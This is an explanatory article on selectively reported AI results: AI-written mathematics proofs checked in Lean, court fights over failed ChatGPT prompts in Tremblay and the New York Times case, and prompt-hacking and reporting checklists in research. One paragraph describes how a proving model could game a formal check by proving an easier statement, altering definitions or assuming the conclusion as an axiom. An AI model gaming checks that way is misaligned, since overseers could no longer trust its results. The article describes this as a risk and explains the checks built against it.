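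These numbers are invented, and the three withdrawals in October suggest a far lower error rate so far. But wrong proofs can convince experts for a while, as OpenAI's proof for problem 2 did in February. In the second round of First Proof, the referees found that AI proofs tended to explain routine steps in great detail and rush through the hardest ones, sometimes citing "standard arguments". A proof may also depend on others from the same release. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given equation has a solution in fractions, and the October solution depends on two other new papers from the release.

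Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement matches the original problem. A model that makes thousands of attempts has thousands of chances to find a loophole. It might prove a similar but easier statement, change a definition so that the claim becomes trivial, or assume the conclusion as an axiom. Adamczewski and Bloom guarded against all three with a program called Comparator, which compares the submitted theorem and every definition it relies on with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel. For the theorem about the zeta function, the formal statement is nine lines and uses the definition in Lean's standard mathematical library, so an expert can read it in a few minutes.

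A mathematician who wants to use a theorem needs only its proof. The success rate still matters to one deciding whether to spend money and time on a model, because a list of correct proofs doesn't show how often the model fails. The published rates for 2026 vary widely.

| Test or release | Solved | Tried | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, round one (OpenAI, by its own estimate) | At least 5 | 10 | 50% or more |
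| First Proof, round two (ETH system) | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| OpenAI's August release | 10 | Not published; 500 by rumour | 2% by rumour |
| *FrontierMath Erdős* (GPT-6 Astra) | 2 | 68 | 3% |
| OpenAI's October release, including partial results | 372 | About 4,000 | 9% |

The drop from 60% in June to 3% or 9% later in the year does not mean the models got worse, because every First Proof problem had a short proof that a person had already found, while an open problem may have no proof that anyone could find with current methods. The 3% and 9% results are also hard to compare, because the models, the problems and the amount of computing all differed, and only the Erdős test required every solution to be in Lean. Comparing the October model with GPT-6 Astra would require running both on the same problems, with the same limits, and publishing every failure.

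## Court disputes over unreported ChatGPT prompts

In copyright lawsuits, OpenAI has asked plaintiffs for the prompts that failed to make ChatGPT reproduce their work. Authors and publishers who sue over a chatbot need examples of it copying them, and they have no reason to volunteer the attempts in which it didn't. Leaving those attempts out makes copying look more frequent than it is, and judges have had to decide whether the other side may see them.

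### The failed summaries in Tremblay v. OpenAI

In 2023 the novelist Paul Tremblay and other authors sued OpenAI in California, claiming that it had trained ChatGPT on their books without permission. Their complaint included some prompts asking ChatGPT to summarise the books and the accurate summaries it gave. OpenAI asked for every prompt and output from the authors' tests, including those that did not support the claim, but the authors refused.

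Before an American civil trial, each side can normally demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. An exception protects "work product", the material that lawyers and their clients prepare for a lawsuit. Otherwise a lawyer could let the opponent do the research and then demand the results. The legal blog Inside Class Actions explains that there are two kinds, with different levels of protection:

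- Fact work product is information that a lawyer's side has gathered. The opponent can get it by showing a substantial need for it and no way to obtain an equivalent without undue hardship.
- Opinion work product reveals what a lawyer thinks about the case, and its protection is nearly absolute.

A record of prompts contains facts, such as ChatGPT giving a useless summary on a certain day. The lawyer's choice of questions and follow-ups also reveals what they expected to work.

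In June 2024 Magistrate Judge Robert Illman, who was handling discovery in the case, ordered the authors to hand over the failed tests. He considered the prompts and outputs closer to fact than to opinion. He also held that the authors had given up any protection for the failed tests by putting a large part of their test results in the complaint.

That August, District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed the order on the failed tests. She reasoned that the prompts were opinion work product because lawyers had written them, and so they contained the lawyers' "mental impressions and opinions about how to interrogate" ChatGPT. According to Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026), OpenAI could not show that the lawyers' thinking was at issue or that it had a compelling need for the material. The authors still had to disclose the prompts and outputs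 behind the examples in their complaint.

Even after the ruling, OpenAI could resend the successful prompts many times and tell the court how often they worked, provided it had kept the version of the model that the authors used. It could also test ChatGPT on the authors' other books. But like any reader who resends a published prompt, it could not find out how many wordings the lawyers had tried and dropped.

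The failed tests might have mattered more in this case than in one about word-for-word copying. ChatGPT could have learned a novel's plot from reviews, so an accurate summary is only indirect evidence that OpenAI trained it on the book. If the failed tests had shown good summaries of widely reviewed books and poor ones of obscure books, that would have supported the explanation that ChatGPT learned the plots from reviews.

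### Who wrote the prompts

In May 2025 another California court followed *Tremblay* in *Concord v. Anthropic*, a case music publishers had brought over song lyrics, and agreed that lawyers' prompts and the resulting answers were work product. The court also ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of five million records of users' prompts and Claude's answers. The publishers could therefore keep their unsuccessful tests private, but both sides would have evidence of how Claude behaved in ordinary use.

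People who test a chatbot without a lawyer have less protection from disclosure. In *United States v. Heppner* (February 2026), a federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant's AI-generated documents were not work product, because he had made them on his own initiative and they did not reflect his lawyer's strategy. An author who tries to make ChatGPT recite a novel before consulting a lawyer might therefore have to disclose the failed attempts.

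The federal rules normally require testifying experts to disclose the facts and data they considered in forming their opinions, although consultants who only help the lawyers are usually exempt. A plaintiff can therefore begin a case with selected examples, but any expert who later testifies about how often a chatbot copies will have to disclose the number of attempts.

### "Tens of thousands of attempts"

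The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Exhibit J of the complaint contained 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from Times articles. Two months later, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had needed "tens of thousands of attempts" to get its results. The Times replied that it had only supplied the openings of its articles and let the model continue.

Both statements can be true, since one is about the number of prompts and the other is about their content. If the Times made 30,000 attempts to get 100 examples, one in 300 succeeded. As with OpenAI's mathematics results, that rate alone would not show whether GPT-4 could readily recite a small share of the articles or could recite many of them, but only very rarely.

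OpenAI may have had its own record of the attempts, including any the Times did not report, unless it had deleted them. The Times and four other groups of news publishers now pursue their claims together as the News Plaintiffs. In a July 2026 motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) state that OpenAI searched its logs for the Exhibit J examples shortly after the Times sued, and that the search covered the API, the service through which programmers send prompts to OpenAI's models.

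Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI also asked the court to order the Times to produce the prompts and outputs used to create Exhibit J, and to let OpenAI question the consultant who had worked on the exhibit. Under the approach in *Tremblay*, OpenAI would get the prompts for the 100 published examples but not those for the failed attempts. But *Tremblay* was decided by a California district court, so it does not bind a court in New York.

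### Possible outputs and common outputs

The number of failed attempts matters for some of the publishers' claims and hardly at all for others.

One long match may be enough to show that OpenAI copied an article into its training data. A model that had never seen the article but could guess each next word correctly half the time, which is generous, would get 40 words in a row right about once in a trillion attempts. Such a match would almost certainly not occur by luck in 30,000 tries, so the failed attempts don't weaken this evidence. OpenAI can still argue that the passage was a widely repeated quotation, or that the model learned it from another website, but neither argument depends on how often the Times tried.

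The number of attempts matters much more for harm to the newspaper's business. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, which in American law permits some copying without permission. One of the four factors a court weighs is the effect on the market for the original. Few people would cancel a subscription if getting one article took 300 attempts, but many might if the first attempt usually worked. A court cannot tell from Exhibit J which is the case, because the Times chose the examples.

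In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI accuses the Times of manipulating prompts in a way that "is not how people use ChatGPT". This is an objection to treating the examples as common, but it does not refute the claim that such outputs are possible. Even a single rare output could infringe copyright, although OpenAI maintains that each such claim would need its own legal analysis.

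### Why the publishers wanted 20 million conversations

The best evidence of what people ordinarily get from ChatGPT is a sample of their conversations chosen without regard to content. The publishers proposed 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, later asked for 120 million, and finally agreed to 20 million. They picked these from a list that showed details such as each conversation's date but not its text, so neither side could favour conversations with or without copying.

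The sample has to be large because copying might be very rare. If one conversation in a million contained a copied passage, a sample of 20,000 would contain none 98% of the time. In a sample of 20 million, the publishers could expect to find about 20.

OpenAI prepared the conversations by removing names and other personal details. In October 2025, OpenAI and the publishers disagreed over whether it would hand over all of them or only those that a search had linked to the publishers' work. In an order dated November 7, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang told OpenAI to produce the whole sample by November 14, or a week after it finished removing the personal details (Wang, 2025).

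OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. It based this figure on the publishers' estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations would be relevant to their requests, or 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI argued that the rest might include letters to partners and questions about immigration status and personal finances, and that removing names would not fully protect these users. It cited the 2006 release of search records for 650,000 anonymous AOL users, one of whom two Times reporters then identified.

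The privacy concern is real, but the conversations without copying are needed to work out how common copying is. OpenAI could have supplied their number without the text, but the result would then have depended on OpenAI's own search. A search for a newspaper's name would miss an article that ChatGPT had copied without naming the source. With the full text, the publishers could look for copied passages by their own methods.

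In December, Wang refused to reconsider the order. She said that if OpenAI never intended to produce all 20 million conversations, it should not have spent time and money removing personal details from all of them. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. OpenAI had relied on a case in which an appeals court protected irrelevant conversations that the government had recorded by wiretap. Stein found that ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest because they had voluntarily given OpenAI their words. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

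### What the conversations contained

The first public results appeared in September 2026, when both sides asked Stein to decide central questions without a trial. The figures below, including those attributed to the publishers' experts, come from OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), so they are one side's account. The court has not ruled on them.

| Whose expert searched | Verbatim copying per million user conversations |
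|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.2 |
| The New York Times and Daily News group | 1.1 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.2 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.08 |
| The Intercept | 0.02 |

OpenAI's figure represents 24 cases in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.8 to 1.8 per million. The experts do not all seem to have searched the same conversations, since The Intercept's rate would mean less than half a case in 20 million. The publishers also own very different numbers of articles. The Times alone is suing over about six million, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, so ChatGPT had far more of its text to copy.

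The copied passages were also short. OpenAI says the longest were 29 and 43 words. This evidence suggests that the long passages in Exhibit J are very different from what people usually get from ChatGPT.

At 1.2 per million, ten billion conversations would still contain about 12,000 copies. The rate also depends heavily on which conversations are counted. Most people in the sample were asking about something other than the news, so their conversations had little chance of containing a newspaper article. If the publishers' early estimate of 200 to 1,200 relevant conversations was right, and the 24 cases were among them, ChatGPT copied text in 2% to 12% of the conversations where copying was a serious possibility. These percentages are very rough, because the estimate was made before anyone had searched the sample. The rate of one in 830,000 covers all uses of ChatGPT, but a publisher worried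 about readers who ask for its articles would want the rate among relevant conversations.

The count also covers only verbatim copying, but the publishers object to close summaries too, and to answers that ChatGPT bases on articles it has just fetched from the web. OpenAI replies that both convey facts, which nobody owns. A search for identical wording cannot measure how often readers accept such an answer in place of the article.

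### When experts tried to make it copy

Experts on both sides also ran deliberate tests and, unlike the original complaint, reported the number of attempts. OpenAI's expert asked its models about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. By the rule of thumb for records with no successes, the true rate for such prompts could still be as high as about 44 per million. That is far above the rate in the user conversations, so the test was too small to confirm the lower rate. In a second test, the expert sent more than 9,400 prompts designed to make the models copy 19 articles, and recovered an average of 2.3% of their text.

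Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis sent over 250 million prompts, in some cases to models that the public could not use. According to OpenAI, they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' articles, and on average under 4.4% of each article's text. OpenAI compares this with an earlier case about Google's book search, which Google won even though the plaintiffs' experts extracted 16% of a book.

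The same result also supports the publishers, because even with a ceiling of 2.6%, the models could reproduce some part of more than 150,000 of the Times's six million articles. The 250 million prompts also work out to at least 23 for each of the 10.8 million articles in the case. If the experts spread them evenly, the 2.6% is closer to a pass@23 than to a pass@1, so a person who sent one such prompt about one article would succeed less often.

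### The dispute over the sample

By the summer of 2026, both sides had changed their positions on the 20 million conversations. OpenAI had said that more than 99.99% of them were unrelated to the claims, but it now needed all of them as the denominator for its rate. The publishers, after fighting to obtain the sample, asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on it.

The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, some of them in breach of a court order. They say it replaced about a tenth of the sample of conversations they had selected, partly because it had deleted the originals. OpenAI delivered the first version of the sample with 19 billion redactions, which Wang said made the data "unusable". A version with fewer redactions arrived a week before evidence gathering ended. The publishers say the remaining redactions hide some of their names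 and web addresses, which makes copied articles harder to find.

Deletions would bias the rate of copying if users were more likely to delete conversations that contained it. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* reports the publishers' argument that people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall would be especially likely to delete their conversations, and their claim that OpenAI destroyed about a third of all user conversations from the month after the Times sued.

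If a third of all conversations were deleted, and copying was ten times as common in them as in the rest, the true rate would be 4.8 per million instead of 1.2. For the overall rate to reach one in a thousand, copying would have to be about 2,500 times as common in the deleted conversations. The deletions could therefore make OpenAI's figure several times too low, but they are unlikely to hide copying that was common across all uses of ChatGPT.

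The publishers ask the court not only to exclude the sample but also to find that ChatGPT's logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" copying, and to tell the jury so. The court would then be settling how often copying occurs as a penalty, without measuring it. The publishers also want to keep using the sample themselves to show how OpenAI's products work and use their content, though not as a representative sample. In effect, they could cite the conversations to show what ChatGPT can do, but OpenAI could not use them as proof of its usual behavior.

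OpenAI denies obstructing the process. In August it accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

If the court excludes the sample of 20 million conversations, others will remain. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI in March to produce 88 million more, from before it installed a filter to block copying. OpenAI says the experts' first reports identified 68 alleged cases of copying in the combined 108 million. That is 0.6 per million, about half the rate in the 20 million alone, although one would expect more copying before the filter. The experts may have counted differently. According to the publishers, the older conversations include none in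 which ChatGPT fetched web pages. OpenAI called these conversations unrepresentative when it was resisting the demand to produce them.

### Where the case stands

The publishers' September motion asks Stein to hold OpenAI liable for copying their articles to train its models. It leaves out their claims about ChatGPT's outputs, which they say must wait until the court decides whether to penalise OpenAI over the logs. Meanwhile, they are pressing similar claims against Microsoft. OpenAI wants a ruling that the training was fair use, and it cites the low rate of copying as one reason. In its October 23 reply to the publishers, it repeated the figure of 24 cases in 20 million, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

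Stein had not ruled by November 2, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). He could decide whether the training was lawful before anyone settles how often ChatGPT copies. A trial about its outputs would probably need both selected examples, to show what the model can reproduce, and a count from ordinary conversations, to show how many readers see the copied text.

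## Unreported prompt trials in research papers and the rules against them

A researcher can try ten prompts and report only the one whose answers support the conclusion they hoped for. OpenAI asked judges for the unreported prompts in its lawsuits, but readers of a paper can't do that. In medicine, researchers have written checklists that ask authors to report their prompts and attempts, but most of the papers checked so far leave much of this out.

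### From p-hacking to prompt hacking

Scientists had a similar problem, called p-hacking, long before chatbots. A statistical test produces a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there is no real difference. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if p is below 0.05. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a p-value below 0.05. If there is no real effect, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of tests, just as pass@k grows with the number of attempts.

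Many researchers admit to practices of this kind. *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (2020) cites a survey of psychologists at major American universities in which 63% said they had failed to report all the outcomes they measured, 46% said they had selectively reported studies that "worked", and 28% said they had left out some of the treatments they tested. Leaving out treatments is the closest parallel to leaving out prompts.

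Trying another prompt is much easier than running another experiment on people. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), which used a language model in place of human participants, warned that researchers could try many prompts and report only the favourable results. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) coined "PARKing", for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes".

Researchers can leave prompt trials unreported without meaning to deceive anyone. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers to compare their meanings. Most of the models had published scores above their median score across a range of plausible prompts. The paper notes that a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development. The resulting score is a poor guide for anyone who writes their own prompt.

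### How often the choice of model or prompt changes a conclusion

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, for example to mark which sentences in a party manifesto are economically right-wing. They then test whether the labels differ between groups. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the choice of model and prompt leads to a wrong conclusion.

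The researchers collected 37 labelling tasks from published studies, along with human labels for each. They wrote or found five to seven reasonable prompts per task and ran them on 18 models, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with the human labels and once with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference that the human labels did not, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

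The overall error rate, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. Random labels would have given 53%. The next table separates two kinds of error for the seven best models. The first column of figures averages the models' published error rates, and the others give the share of hypotheses for which at least one combination produced the error.

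| Error | One combination, seven best models | At least one combination, seven best models | At least one combination, all 18 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a difference that the human labels do not show | 27% | 69.7% | 94.4% |
| Missing a difference that they do show | 33% | 68.1% | 98.1% |

The first column corresponds to pass@1 and the others to pass@k, except that "success" here means a wrong answer. With all 18 models, a determined researcher could also have reversed 68.3% of the real differences.

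Baumann and colleagues say that "a handful of prompt paraphrases" is enough to make virtually anything look significant. However, their finding that a false result was possible for 94.4% of hypotheses comes from trying at least 90 combinations of model and prompt per hypothesis, including some with very weak models. With the seven best models, there were at least 35 combinations, and a false result was possible for 69.7% of hypotheses. If those combinations had failed independently, a false result would have been possible for practically every hypothesis. Because good models tend to make the same mistakes, the 35 or more combinations produced only as many false results as slightly fewer than four independent tries would.

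The 27% in the first column is also much higher than the 5% that a significance test normally allows. One reason may be that a model makes more mistakes in one group than in the other. If it marks every sentence about tax as right-wing and one party writes more about tax, the labels will differ between the parties for reasons unrelated to ideology. Some errors are less serious. A p-value of 0.06 with human labels and 0.04 with a model's labels counts as a wrong conclusion, even though the results are almost the same. Error rates approached 70% near the 0.05 threshold but remained substantial far from it.

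Prompt style accounted for less than 1% of the variation in errors that the researchers' statistical analysis could explain, but the analysis explained only 15% of all the variation. It recorded only whether each prompt included examples and how detailed it was, so two paraphrases of the same type counted as identical. In the Wharton experiments, "please" and "I order you" made little difference on average but a large difference on individual questions, and a researcher who needs one favourable result can exploit such differences.

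The models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. Size alone brought diminishing returns. The error rate of Meta's Llama models fell by 14 percentage points from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters (the values set in training), but by only 5 points from 8 billion to 70 billion.

### The min-p dispute

Researchers who propose a new method can also give it more tries than its rivals. A prominent example involves min-p, a rule for choosing the next token that excludes any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. An older rule, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up a set share of the probability, and basic sampling excludes nothing. The paper that introduced min-p claimed that the rule made text better and more varied. The paper received the 18th-highest review score at ICLR 2025, a leading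 machine-learning conference.

*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined the evidence for min-p. In the original study, people scored texts made with min-p, top-p and basic sampling, but the original paper left out the scores for basic sampling, a third of the total. It also combined results from different settings in a single test, then claimed that min-p scored higher than top-p "across all settings".

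Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 separate tests, comparing min-p with each of the other two rules on quality and variety at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five. After a standard correction for 12 tests, which lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004, it was significantly better in one. The correction is strict, and chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result in 12 on average, so the five results may reflect a real advantage in some settings, but they do not support the claim that min-p was consistently better.

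The number of settings tried mattered in the other experiments. In one, where an AI judge compared texts made with the different rules, the original researchers had tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for basic sampling. By the bell-curve figures given earlier, the best of ten equally good settings will score on average 1.54 standard deviations above a single one through luck alone.

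The paper also reported the higher of two scores for min-p (52.01% of comparisons won, against 50.14% with another setting) but the lower of two for top-p (50.07%, against 50.43%). That gave min-p a lead of 1.9 points. The lead would have been 1.6 points using the higher score for both, and 0.8 points using the average for both.

To make a fair comparison, the critics ran a set of school-level mathematics problems with many combinations of temperature and other settings. For each rule, they drew the same number of combinations at random, from 1 to 100, and kept the best score. They repeated this 150 times and averaged the results. Min-p did about as well as its rivals or worse. When the original authors objected that the prompts were in the wrong format for most of the models, the critics ran the test again, and min-p scored higher for 2 of 12 models.

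According to the critics, the original authors added the missing human scores to the final version of the paper but did not change its conclusions. They said that the settings meant to produce less varied text had been "quite experimental" and that critics should focus on the others. They also ran a new human study with different texts, settings and scoring instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues interpreted its results as showing that min-p led mainly under conditions where all the texts were worse. The original authors also withdrew a claim that 54,000 software projects used min-p. They had based it on a search for "min-p" that produced many false matches.

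The critics could find the missing scores because the original authors had published their data. That data would not have revealed any trials the authors never recorded.

### What the medical checklists require

Medical researchers have produced three checklists for papers that test language models. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers medical research on language models in general. CHART, described in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025), covers tests of chatbots that give health advice or summarise medical evidence. MI-CLEAR-LLM covers tests of accuracy, and its current version appears in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025).

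| Checklist | Prompts | Number of attempts | Repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-CLEAR-LLM | Full text of representative prompts, "copy-paste ready" | "Number of querying attempts made" | "Method for synthesizing multiple responses", with reasons |
| CHART | Items on prompt engineering; a diagram with blanks for the number and sources of prompts | Blanks for "Chat sessions" and "Repeat queries" | A blank for the number of "Discrepancies" |
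| TRIPOD-LLM | "processes used during prompt design, curation, and selection" | No separate item | "consistency of outputs", as part of prompt engineering |

MI-CLEAR-LLM is the most specific about retries. It also calls for a summary of how researchers improved their prompts, such as the number of rounds and the interim versions. Park and colleagues say that reporting unsuccessful prompts "can be valuable" because it could save other researchers from repeating failures, but they do not discuss it as a check on selective reporting.

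An example they quote shows why the rule for combining answers matters. In a test on published radiology cases, researchers asked each model about each case five times, and the model gave three possible diagnoses each time. They counted the result as correct if any of the five answers included the right diagnosis, so a model had up to 15 guesses per case. Because the paper stated this rule, readers can see that the score is a pass@5 and that a doctor who asks once should expect lower accuracy.

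### How many papers comply

Two audits counted how many papers report such details. *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) examined 159 papers published in leading medical journals between November 2022 and June 2024. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 246 radiology papers published up to the end of 2024.

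| What the paper reported | Leading medical journals (159 papers) | Radiology (246 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact or full prompts | 49.1% | 41.1% |
| Number of attempts | 15.7% | 22.8% |
| Date when the authors used the model | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| How consistent repeated answers were | 12.7% | 11.4% |

About four in five papers did not report how many times the researchers asked each question. Of the 56 radiology papers that did, 51 reported asking more than once, and 42 of those explained how the researchers combined the answers. Many of the other researchers may have asked only once and seen no need to say so, but readers cannot tell their papers from ones that report only the best of several answers.

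Neither audit counted how many prompts researchers had tried and dropped. The closest figure is from Ko and colleagues, who found that 46.5% of papers described steps taken to create the prompts. Only 13.2% made clear whether any of the test questions had also been used to train the model or develop the prompts.

The audits provide little evidence about whether the checklists work. All the papers in the first audit were published before MI-CLEAR-LLM existed. In the second, the share of papers with full prompts fell from 51.6% before TRIPOD-LLM appeared online in July 2024 to 30.3% afterwards. The checklist is unlikely to have caused the drop, since researchers had probably written many of the later papers before they could have read it. Suh and colleagues found no steady trend within either period. One radiologist, Chong Hyun Suh, worked on both audits and on MI-CLEAR-LLM, so an audit by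 an unconnected team would be useful.

Other reviews also found poor reporting. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* covered 137 papers from the first year after ChatGPT's release, and none described the model in enough detail for others to repeat the experiment. In July 2026, *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* found only eight papers on its subject. None gave its full prompts, and one cited a reporting guideline for language models.

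Some recent authors do follow the rules. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a 2026 test of nutrition advice, used questions fixed in advance and attached a completed CHART checklist.

### Trials that nobody recorded

A completed checklist lets readers interpret a score, but its accuracy depends on the authors' honesty and memory. Someone who tried thirty prompts over several weeks may sincerely remember only five. A journal editor would notice if the number of attempts were missing, but couldn't tell from the checklist if it was wrong.

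Preregistration is meant to prevent unreported trials. Researchers publish their plan before they begin, so readers can compare it with the final paper. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the models, prompts and settings, then reporting the results of every registered combination. Earlier, *Risk or Chance?* (2024) proposed examining whether preregistration would suit research on how people use computers. In medicine, CHART has an item on the study protocol, while TRIPOD-LLM's items on protocol and registration apply only when researchers test a model in actual clinical work.

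Researchers have tried weaker safeguards than public registration. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, a 2026 test of answers to patients with impaired vision, recorded its prompting strategies and test dates as the work progressed. Such notes protect against faulty memory, but they are private, so outsiders can't check them as they can a public registration.

Preregistration is also easier to get around with a chatbot than in a drug trial. A researcher who already has the test questions can secretly run the whole study in an afternoon and then register the prompt that worked, which a drug company cannot do with a trial. Registering a prompt therefore protects much better against this if the researcher does not yet have the test data.

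Separate test data can provide that protection, and some medical researchers already use it. Park and colleagues cite a project in which researchers wrote 160 fictitious liver-scan reports, used 20 to develop their prompts and kept 140 for the test. Suppose ten prompts each answer correctly 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. The best would score about 93% on the 20 development reports, but the chosen prompt should score about 80% on the other 140. If the researchers instead tried all ten prompts on the 140 test reports and published the best score, that score would be about 85%. In practice, prompts share many mistakes, so the gain from choosing the best score would be smaller.

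With this method, researchers can try any number of prompts without recording them, provided they run only the final one on the test data. But the people writing the prompts must not see the test questions, and Park and colleagues recommend stating whether they saw them. Readers still have to trust that the researchers ran the test only once, unless someone else holds the questions, as the organisers of First Proof did in mathematics.

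Researchers can also share records of their prompts. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* published the code for all its experiments, so anyone could see exactly how it produced the results. REFINE, another checklist, includes a "prompt engineering protocol with versioning", a record of how the prompts changed. But researchers can leave failed trials out of a shared record. Medical prompts can also contain patients' records, which researchers cannot simply publish.

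Keeping a log takes little effort if software does it automatically. Making the log useful takes more work, because someone has to separate serious trials from typing errors, failed connections and tests of the answer format. Running every reasonable combination of model and prompt also takes more computing. A researcher who labels 10,000 texts with one model and one prompt needs 10,000 answers, while seven models with five prompts each would need 350,000. The critics of min-p used about 6,000 hours of computing on powerful chips for their tests on mathematics problems.

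Unlike keeping a log, testing many wordings is something other people can do without knowing what the original researcher tried. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* did this for one of its experiments by translating the prompt into other languages and back into English, which changed the wording in ways the researchers did not fully control. If a finding appears with the published prompt but disappears with most paraphrases, readers have reason to doubt it, no matter how many trials the authors report.

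Even perfect disclosure would not prevent all false findings in text labelling. With the seven best models in Baumann and colleagues' experiment, preregistering one combination would have stopped a researcher from raising the rate of false findings from 27% to about 70%, but it would not have reduced the 27%, which comes from the models' own labelling errors. Using only 100 human labels and none from a model lowered the rate to about 10%, but such a small sample misses many real differences. Statistical methods that use human labels to correct the model's errors lowered false findings to the usual level, but sometimes increased the share of missed differences by as much as 60 percentage points.
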